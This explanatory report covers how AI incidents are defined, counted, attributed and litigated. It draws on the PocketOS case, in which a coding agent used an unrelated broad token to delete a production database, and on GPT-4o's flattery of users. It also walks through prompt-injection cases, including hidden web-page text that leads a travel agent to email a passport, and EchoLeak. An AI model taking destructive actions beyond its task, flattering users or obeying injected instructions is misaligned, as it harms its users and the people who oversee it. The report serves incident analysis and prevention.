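# Tracing and reporting failures spread across many deployed AI systems

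## What counts as an AI incident, and who stands between a model and the harm?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system is implicated in real harm, such as an injury, a financial loss or a violation of someone's rights. Since about 2020, independent groups and international bodies have collected public records of such events, and some governments now require companies to report the most serious ones. They follow the example of commercial aviation, which owes much of its growing safety to a shared archive of past accidents, as *Defining an "AI Incident"* notes. That paper comes from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of documents about harms from AI.

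AI differs from aviation in how its products are built. A few companies train the large models that thousands of products run on. A harm may start in the model, in an application that another company built on it, in the way a customer set up the application, or in the interaction of several agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools such as browsers, code or payment services. A diffuse failure is one whose harm or causes are spread over many deployments, companies or agents. Attribution means establishing which system acted and what caused it to act that way, which is separate from deciding who is legally responsible. Even a case with one agent and one company's data can involve half a dozen parties.

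### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for rental businesses, mostly car-rental firms, which use it for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent was working on the company's code. The agent ran inside Cursor, a coding application from Anysphere, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the sequence of events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

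The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service where engineers test changes away from live data, when it ran into a credential mismatch. To clear the error, it tried to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. This required an API token, which software uses as a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the whole account, including the ability to delete volumes. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's servers carried it out without asking for confirmation. Within nine seconds, the command had deleted the live database and the backups stored in the same volume.

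Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than thirty hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS had fallen back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

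Railway published its own account, which gives the same deletion command as Crane's even though the two companies had opposed interests. Crane writes that nobody could restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. But Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or one project, though he concedes that the set-up process steered customers towards the broadest kind. Crane is still partly right, because apart from a login scheme for third-party apps, Abdelwahab describes no token that would allow changes to domains and forbid deletion.

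The evidence is weakest on why the agent acted as it did. When Crane asked it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the safety rules it had broken. The news site Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A language model composes such an explanation after the event, and the explanation can be plausible but wrong about what led to the command.

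### The parties and what each could see

The table sets out the parties. The entries for Anthropic and Anysphere are inferences from how such products usually work.

| Party | In this case | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the model | Anthropic | Text going into and out of the model, at most; nothing of what the volume held |
| Application maker: builds a product on the model (sometimes called a wrapper) | Anysphere | Its own instructions to the model, and probably the agent's session |
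| Deployer: puts the system to use | PocketOS | The agent's session and explanation, and its own missing data; not Railway's offsite backups |
| User: gives the agent its task | Someone at PocketOS, perhaps Crane | The agent's steps as they appeared on screen |
| Supplier of tools or hosting | Railway | A valid request to delete, and its own backups |
| People harmed | Car-rental firms and their customers | Missing bookings |

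Railway's software carried out the deletion. Abdelwahab writes that the API executed the request just as it would have executed one from an engineer or an automated script. Someone had to look at the session on PocketOS's side to connect the command with Cursor and Claude. A driver at a rental counter could not tell that AI was involved.

The same scattering occurs on a larger scale. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the signs of an incident may be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and application developers, so no single actor sees them all. Automatic monitoring also leaves gaps. The paper cites an analysis of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of cases. Where the effects are diffuse, it adds, detection may depend entirely on reports from the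 people affected.

Public records simplify this chain. The AI Incident Database's entry for PocketOS, *Incident 1469*, lists Anthropic, Cursor and Anysphere as alleged developers, a term the database uses for anyone who built or supplied the AI technology. It lists PocketOS and Crane as deployers. Railway itself is listed as neither, and only its API and storage volumes appear, among the implicated systems. Yet Crane called Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's. Because the record is organized around who built the AI, who deployed it and who was harmed, it has no obvious place for a hosting company whose ordinary software let the action through.

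The database's test of causation is also deliberately loose. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The PocketOS deletion passes this test easily, but a token with narrower permissions, a delay before deletion or a working guardrail in Cursor might each have prevented the loss too. The test can establish that the AI system was one of the causes, but it can't single out one cause from several that were all necessary.

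### Incident, near miss and hazard

The PocketOS deletion was an incident even though the data came back, because the rental firms had already lost a working Saturday. A near miss, by contrast, is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard is a condition or behaviour that could lead to an incident.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, arrange these as stages. A hazard inside a system meets outside circumstances, which they call a situation, and a near miss or a harm event may follow. At PocketOS, the token was a hazard the whole time it was in the file because it had excessive permissions. The situation arose when an agent that could read the file ran into an error. If someone had stopped the command in time, the result would have been a near miss.

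Definitions of "AI incident" differ mainly over whether near misses count. Wei and Heim include them. Aviation in effect does too, since it defines an "accident" as involving substantial damage or loss of life and an "incident" as an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. Wei and Heim found no consensus on the meaning of "AI incident" as of July 2025, and a year later Sidhu and colleagues still listed the boundary between incident and near miss as an open problem.

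The three best-known public collections draw it in three places:

- The AI Incident Database records an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. It therefore takes in near misses, on one condition: something outside the system must have prevented the harm. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power is a near harm, while a robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually is not. A risk that has not yet produced an event is an "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) compare issues to vulnerabilities in computer security, which exist before anyone exploits them.
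- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires actual harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists four kinds: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that is only potentially harmful is a "hazard", so the OECD's hazard is a wider class that includes near misses.
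- The AIAAIC Repository, whose initials stand for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, accepts potential harm but adds a different filter. Its definition, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, begins with "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public", and the event must take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The repository keeps a separate list of issues and gives weight to broad effects such as lost jobs and misleading marketing, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

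Suppose a fraudster clones a relative's voice and persuades someone to transfer money, but a bank employee stops the transfer. Atherton and McGregor use this example, and their database can record it as a near harm, provided that someone has documented the chain of events. Under the OECD's wording it is a hazard because no money moved, unless the target's distress amounts to an injury to health. The AIAAIC definition requires publicity, so there is no incident to record if the bank and the customer keep the matter to themselves. Even after a news story, an editor would have to decide whether an averted loss counts as a disruption or a crisis.

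The PocketOS case would be harder to classify if Railway's API had held deletions for 48 hours before making them final, as its dashboard already did, and Crane had noticed the pending deletion and pressed undo. The OECD would classify this as a hazard. For the AI Incident Database, the answer depends on where the AI system ends. Under its guide, tools and workflows can be part of the system, and *Incident 1469* lists Railway's API among the implicated systems. The delay therefore looks like a built-in safeguard that worked, which would rule the event out. However, Crane pressing undo looks much like the worker cutting the robot's power. Two careful editors could disagree about the classification, but the lesson about tokens would be the same either way.

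Sidhu and colleagues point out that neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, defines "incident" itself. Each defines a narrower class of reportable event.

### One incident or a thousand?

Even if people agreed on what harm means, they could still count it differently. Suppose a thousand companies had run the same agent beside the same kind of token, and each had lost the bookings of fifty customers. Counting flaws gives one, which is the number an engineer needs to repair the flaw. Counting affected deployments gives a thousand, which an insurer needs to estimate how often such set-ups fail. Counting harmed customers gives fifty thousand, which is the best guide to how much harm was done.

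The choice also affects what a reporting rule covers. If a rule covered losses above one million dollars per event, it would apply to a single event that cost five million dollars but not to a thousand events that cost five thousand dollars each, even though the flaw and the total loss were the same.

One of the open problems Sidhu and colleagues list is how to count harm from one model when that harm is spread across many people or many separate deployments. The OECD's definition allows a "series of events" to be one incident but does not specify how the events must be related. The AI Incident Database has more specific rules. It keeps several reports about one event in one record. It calls a new event that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms a "variant", and normally groups it under the first known case. Editors may still open a separate record when grouping would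 hide distinct actors, places or responses, and a coordinated campaign can have its own record alongside records of individual events within it.

Under these rules, an editor can call two events variants only after learning which system was involved in each and roughly what went wrong. Crane's post lists earlier trouble with Cursor, including a case in December 2025 in which an agent deleted files after the user had typed an instruction not to run anything. Cursor was the application in both cases, but Crane does not name the model in the earlier one. A Cursor team member traced that case to a bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent, which is a different mechanism from an overpowered token. Atherton and McGregor would probably have an editor link the two as related incidents rather than call them variants.

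Diffuse failures are less likely to be counted as incidents. Under the guide, editors should treat a source that shows only a statistical pattern, such as a disparity across many decisions, as evidence of an issue until someone can identify the underlying cases. This keeps the archive verifiable, but a flaw that does a little damage in each of a thousand places may add nothing to the incident count if nobody documents an individual case.

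### From an event to a lesson

Other companies can benefit from an event only after five steps. Someone has to notice it, attribute it to a system and a cause, report it outside the company concerned, and investigate it. Then others have to apply the lesson.

The early steps were easy in the PocketOS case. The loss was immediate and total, so Crane noticed it within minutes, and he could see from the agent's session which system had acted. He reported it in a public post. News outlets covered the post, and the AI Incident Database attached three of their articles to its record. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry whose text is AI-generated, classes the event as an incident because the harm was real, and does not mention that the data was recovered.

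The later steps were less complete. Railway examined its API and explained the fault, but Tom's Hardware, reporting after the recovery, had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion through its API. This protects Railway's customers, but customers of other hosts whose APIs delete immediately remain as exposed as PocketOS was on 24 April until those hosts make the same change.

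## Why is it hard to establish the cause of a failure spread across many systems?

After a failure, people want to know which system acted, why it acted that way, and who is responsible for the harm. In a simple accident, one discovery may answer all three questions. A mechanic who finds a badly fitted brake pad knows which part failed, why the car did not stop, and which garage to blame. When an AI system is involved, investigators often find the answers separately and never find some of them.

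On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The system at fault was known, but as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company hypothesized that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the flattery. Identifying the model also did not settle who would be liable if, say, a user had lost money on a business plan that the model had praised. EU courts will soon be able to hold a company liable for a failure even if nobody has fully explained it.

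### Four forms of diffuse failure

The simplest such failure is one flaw in a model that many products share. Each product's customers see a fault in that product and complain to the company that sells it. Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether two products use the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, while random choice among the wrong options would have produced about 33%. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Someone investigating a bad answer from each would probably look for two separate causes.

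Parts can also fail together even when each works as intended. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that looks up order histories through an API. The API limits how many requests it accepts, and when that limit blocks a lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead. Suppose a customer asks which replacement battery to buy at a busy hour. The limit blocks the lookup, and the agent recommends a battery that suits most devices but overheats in hers. The limit protects the shop's server, and generic advice is a sensible fallback. Testing either part alone would find nothing wrong, and it may be nobody's job to test them together.

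Other failures do so little damage in each place that nobody notices them. Suppose an invoicing assistant overcharges by €2 on one invoice in 200. A customer who receives one invoice a month will be overcharged about once every 17 years and will probably assume it was a one-off mistake. Across ten million invoices a month, the overcharges total €100,000. Sidhu and colleagues report that some researchers want companies to report all incidents, however minor, because harms that look insignificant alone can be severe in total.

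Agents that respond to one another can produce a result that none of them would produce alone. Two simple pricing programs did this on Amazon in 2011, as the biologist Michael Eisen described. One bookseller's program priced a textbook about flies at 0.9983 times a rival's price, to undercut it slightly. The rival's program charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each full round raised both prices by about 27%, and the more expensive copy reached $23.7 million before anyone stepped in. Both programs followed their rules correctly, and an engineer who read only one of them would have found a harmless rule. The cause of a failure is harder to trace when the agents are built on language models, because one agent's output becomes another's input and no fixed formula links an agent's input to its output.

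### The "but for" test

Lawyers usually begin with the "but for" test, under which something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The AI Incident Database's test of causation is a loose version of this test.

Several factors can pass the test at once, as in the PocketOS case, but identifying them still helps with prevention. In one of Ezell and colleagues' examples, an agent reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, and sends a user's private data to a stranger. Either better filtering of the agent's input or a block on the malicious page would have prevented the leak, so the developer can improve the filter and the deployer can restrict which sites the agent may visit.

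The but-for test, under which a fault is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it, fails when either of two faults would have been enough. In the textbook case, two fires start separately, merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so by this test neither is a cause. The same could happen at a lender that screens every application with models from two companies and refuses anyone either model flags. If both wrongly flag the same applicant, each company can truthfully say that the lender would have refused her anyway.

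Some American courts avoid this result by asking whether a factor was "substantial" in causing the harm. The legal scholar Richard Wright offered a more exact rule in 1985, under which a factor is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the harm. One model's flag and the lender's policy are together sufficient for a refusal, but the policy alone is not, so that flag is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other flag.

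Wright's rule is less useful where contributions are numerous and small. Suppose 10,000 agents keep retrying a request to a booking server, and 6,000 are enough to make it collapse. Removing any one agent would not have prevented the collapse, but each belongs to some group of 6,000 that would have been enough to cause it, so all 10,000 count as causes under the rule.

To apply either test, an investigator also has to decide what the company would have used instead of the AI system. If it would have bought a rival's model that made the same mistake, the harm would have happened anyway. How often this is true depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

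### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If two products are wrong in 10% and 5% of cases, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together in 0.5% of cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how the figure changes when errors are correlated. They consider two models that judge the same false claims. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model wrongly accepts such a claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept it is:

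p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model is wrong in 10% of cases and another in 5%, they can both be wrong in up to 5% of cases, which happens when the more accurate model is wrong only in cases where the other is too. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.5% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26, both are wrong in 2.2% of cases, more than four times as many. The researchers found an average correlation of 0.26 between models from different families when they read the models' judgments from their internal activity.

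Kim and colleagues made the broadest measurements, using existing answers from 349 models to one set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions and from 71 models to another set of 14,042. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average in the first set and 60% in the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 13% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

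Comparing models' agreement on wrong answers with random choice can overstate the evidence for a common cause, because some wrong answers are tempting enough that unrelated people would choose them too. Shared errors have the same practical effect whatever their cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

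*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used such correlations to estimate how many independent opinions a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how the sentences in 1,000 pairs related to each other, with the majority view of 100 people taken as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. People disagreed about many of the pairs, but difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

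Comparing models two at a time may still understate the risk that all of them fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

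A mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure shared by every model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, checked for this with an audit that flagged 5.5% of the items as possible answer-key errors. Removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%.

Buying from different suppliers offers limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues found that correlation fell from 0.36 within model families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models, that share rose slightly. The estimation study could not distinguish models of the same family from others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models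 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as explanations, but does not establish which matters most.

To study how shared judgments could affect job applicants, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of its ranking for the same job. Around 20% of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with about 0.3% (0.75 to the power of 20) if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the gap is not all error. But an applicant misjudged by the models at all 20 firms would see 20 ordinary rejections, and each firm would see only its own.

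All of these studies tested models on fixed tasks. They didn't test finished products, whose instructions, tools and safeguards could make errors more or less alike. Still, the studies show that nobody should assume separate products fail independently. If two products give the same wrong answer, an investigator can't conclude from that alone that they run on the same model. A company that says any other model would have made the same mistake will also sometimes be right.

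### The problem of many hands

Even with a complete causal account, there may be nobody to answer for the harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson argued for judging each official by their own contribution and by whether they acted knowingly and freely. He rejected the common solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organization as a whole. He also examined officials' excuses, including that someone else would have done the same. The two screening companies in the lending example could offer that excuse.

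The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main case was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The causes included software errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor testing, which were the work of different people. Nissenbaum described three further barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. One of her remedies was strict liability, under which a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if the producer wasn't careless. She distinguished liability from accountability because a victim can receive compensation without anyone explaining their part in the harm.

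### Compensation when nobody can prove the cause

The EU will soon apply strict liability to software, including AI. The European Parliament and Council's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, while rules from 1985 still govern products already on the market by then. A claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove when the company holds the evidence.

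Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough to make the claim plausible can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Article 10 then requires the court to presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
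- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances.

If the claimant proves a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

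Suppose an agent sold for home use deletes the only copies of a family's photographs. The family can show the deletion and ask for the company's records of the session. If the company withholds them, the court presumes a defect. If the company hands them over and experts still can't explain the deletion, the family can rely on the rule for complex cases.

The directive also spares the family from having to work out how much of the harm each company caused. A business that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, even if it built the product on another company's model. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, and this probably includes the model's developer. If several companies are liable, the family can claim the full amount from any one of them and leave the companies to divide it among themselves. The fault of an outside party does not reduce what the family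 receives.

PocketOS would get nothing under these rules, even for a deletion after 8 December. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. The drivers who lost their bookings suffered no injury and no damage to their own property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly says that a company selling a payment agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

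The presumptions also do not identify which system acted. A claimant must identify the product they are complaining about, and the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company has, so it may yield little if nobody kept a log. In many countries, a company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An overview by the law firm Covington (2025), last updated in August 2026, lists nine countries that have chosen to keep this defence, including Germany, while Finland's draft law omits it.

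The directive takes effect through national laws, and some are late. Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs by August, according to Covington. Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, as Januschewsky reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

### Should claimants have an easier burden?

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims outside product liability. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link unless the defendant rebutted it (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Euronews, 2025), and did so that October.

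The main argument for easing the burden of proof is that companies know far more about their products than the people they harm. The Product Liability Directive gives this reason, according to the National Law Review. Another argument is that without common rules, AI liability depends on 27 national legal systems. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the withdrawn proposal, made this argument in ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. It supports one rule across the EU, but it does not show how demanding that rule should be.

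Opponents of new liability rules mostly say they are unnecessary or too early. Parliament's consumer protection committee called the AI Liability Directive premature in 2025. When Socialist and Green members asked for new liability rules in October 2026, after the summer's agent incidents, the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). But the Act sets safety rules, and the withdrawn directive was meant to complement them by giving consumers a civil claim (IPWatchdog, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025).

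A stronger objection is that presumptions will sometimes make a company pay for harm it did not cause. The risk is greatest when the company cannot explain the failure either, because it then has little evidence to rebut the presumption. A small company that built its product on someone else's model may often be in this position. The objection is weaker for the model's developer. OpenAI did not know for certain why GPT-4o flattered its users, but it could test its training changes separately and together, which no user could do.

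## What evidence links a harm to a particular model, application or agent?

An AI agent's log is the main record of what it did, and stores the system's inputs, outputs and actions. A complete log usually shows which system acted. To find out why it acted, an investigator may also need the system's design documents, details of its tools, and a second run of the same task under changed conditions.

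Ezell and colleagues offer a framework that links possible causes to the records that would test them. It borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's mistake back to poor supervision and the airline's practices. For AI agents, the possible causes lie in the system, its context and the agent's handling of the task. Ezell and colleagues call mistakes in handling the task "cognitive errors", but they use the term only for visible flaws in behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

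### A leaked passport

Suppose Ines books her trips through a travel agency whose website offers an AI agent. A software company built the agent on another company's model. The agent can browse the web, open the travel documents she has uploaded and send email from her account. On 3 March, she asks it to find a guesthouse in Porto. One guesthouse's page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI agents to email the guest's passport to an address "for pre-registration". The agent does so. On 12 April, a bank writes to Ines about a loan taken out in her name, and she finds the agent's email in her sent folder.

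Causes in the system are the same in every session. They include the training data and feedback, the training method, the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), and the scaffolding (the code that carries text and commands between the model and its tools). In Ines's case, the scaffolding may have had no filter for hidden text, or a filter that missed it. The filter's logs would show which, and a change log would show whether somebody had altered the filter shortly before 3 March.

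Causes in the context come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encounters. In this case they include the guesthouse's page and the agent's permission to email passports without asking, which it did not need for a room search. The evidence for them is Ines's request, the page exactly as the agent received it, the permissions she had granted, and each command to the email tool.

An agent handling a task can make mistakes when it observes, interprets, decides or acts. Ines's agent may have mistaken the hidden text for part of her request, or it may have recognised that the text came from the page and followed it anyway. The repair depends on which happened, since marking web content more clearly might prevent the first mistake but would do little to prevent the second. The best evidence is the reasoning trace, the text that many models write while working through a task. However,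 Ezell and colleagues caution that a trace does not always match the process that produced the action.

In 2025, security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified them and complied. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace and the details of Microsoft's defences.

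### Who holds the records, and for how long

In an ordinary commercial arrangement, the records of Ines's case would probably be scattered like this:

| Record | Who probably holds it | How it could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Model's inputs, outputs and reasoning trace | Developer; the application maker may have part of it | Routine deletion |
| System prompt, filter logs, change log | Application maker | Overwritten in an update |
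| Ines's request and the permissions she gave | Travel agency; Ines | She changes her settings |
| Hidden text on the page | Guesthouse's web host; the agent's log, if it stores pages | The attacker removes it |
| Email with the passport | Ines's email provider | Somebody empties the folder |
| Exact model version and settings | Developer | The developer retires the model |

Records may be routinely deleted before anyone asks for them. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Ines learned of the loan 40 days after the leak, so under those terms the developer would have deleted its copy unless an automatic check had flagged the session. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they store nothing by default.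 If the software company had such an agreement, its own log might be the only one.

Even a log that survives can leave out evidence needed to explain the harm. A log of only the agent's outputs would show the email to the stranger but not the text that prompted it. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that in the earlier TraceElephant benchmark, full logs with the agents' inputs and context improved attribution by up to 76.5% over logs of outputs alone. Ezell and colleagues recommend a separate log for each component, because one agent may contain several models, such as one that writes a response and another that checks it. Even these logs can miss facts from outside the session. If Ines had accepted a data-sharing policy in the browser a week earlier, the log for 3 March might not show it.

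They advise keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an investigation begins. Each entry should include the time, the version of the model or component, and anonymized codes for the user and session. They also suggest storing logs longer when an agent can spend money or use someone's accounts, even if nobody has reported a problem. Ines's agent might have qualified for longer storage because it had access to her email.

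### Running the failure again

Suppose the log survives and shows that the agent opened the page and then sent the passport. The hidden text looks like the cause, but the agent may send passports to every guesthouse because the agency's system prompt tells it to register guests early. To find out, an investigator could restore the agent to its state just before it read the page, remove the hidden text and let it continue.

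Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should run a counterfactual experiment, or use a method validated against such experiments. They illustrate the danger of relying on logs with a collection of attacks on agents. Among the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% had reached the agent through responses from online services, but 84.6% of the classified test tasks delivered their attack that way. The high share among successful attacks could therefore reflect how the collection was built, rather than a particular weakness in how agents handle those responses.

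Restoring an agent's environment exactly can be hard because a saved copy may leave out something that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, restored each one and compared what followed with the uninterrupted run. The restored runs differed in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Each saved copy had passed an integrity check, and five runs restored from the same copy always matched one another. But the copies had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. When the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched the uninterrupted one. The task ended with the same final result in every case, so comparing only final results would have missed the differences.

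That test did not involve a language model, which would have added randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that exact replay may be unavailable for models that a company hosts on its own servers. An investigator can still compare how often the failure occurs with and without a suspected cause. If Ines's agent sent the passport in 40 of 50 runs with the hidden text and in none of 50 runs without it, the text would very probably be a cause, even though nobody could reproduce the events of 3 March exactly.

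This comparison requires the version of the model that acted on 3 March. If the developer has since replaced it, a test shows only how the new version behaves, and a good result may mean that the update fixed the fault. Ezell and colleagues therefore want incident reports to give the exact version and settings, and want developers to be ready to give investigators access to that version in severe cases. Public documents may not describe the version involved. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observed in *IDs for AI Systems* that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the public document describing the model's behaviour and risks.

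Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so an investigator can keep the exact version and test it for as long as necessary. Finding out who ran it is difficult. The developer cannot see private runs, and the only log is on the operator's machine, if the operator kept one. A hash, a short code computed from the weights, helps little. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that all agents started from the same release share the same hash, so it identifies the release and not a particular agent. Retraining the model even slightly also changes the hash.

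### Can software find the faulty step?

Reading logs by hand is slow, especially when several agents pass work to one another. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked three experts to examine 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The work took 84 hours in total, almost half an hour per run. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers before the three discussed them.

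Their labels became Who&When, a benchmark for automatic failure attribution. A program reads the log of a failed run and names the responsible agent and the step at which the decisive error occurred. In the benchmark's notation, Z(τ) is 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replacing agent i's mistake at step t with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to match, gives a new run τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if:

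Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

This is the but-for test applied to a single step. If several mistakes pass the test, the benchmark counts the earliest. However, the experts judged by reading and did not rerun the tasks with the mistakes corrected.

In one run, the system had to count how many films appeared in two top-ten lists. An agent retrieved the correct ranking at step 12. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in that ranking, which led the system to answer five instead of six at step 19.

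The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the step. Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces how a suspected error spread. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) also checks whether each agent faithfully used the information it received. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) works backwards from the final failure and looks separately for agents stuck in loops.

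| Study | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | Who&When, 58 runs of one hand-built system | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| *Error-Propagation Modeling* | The same 58 runs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
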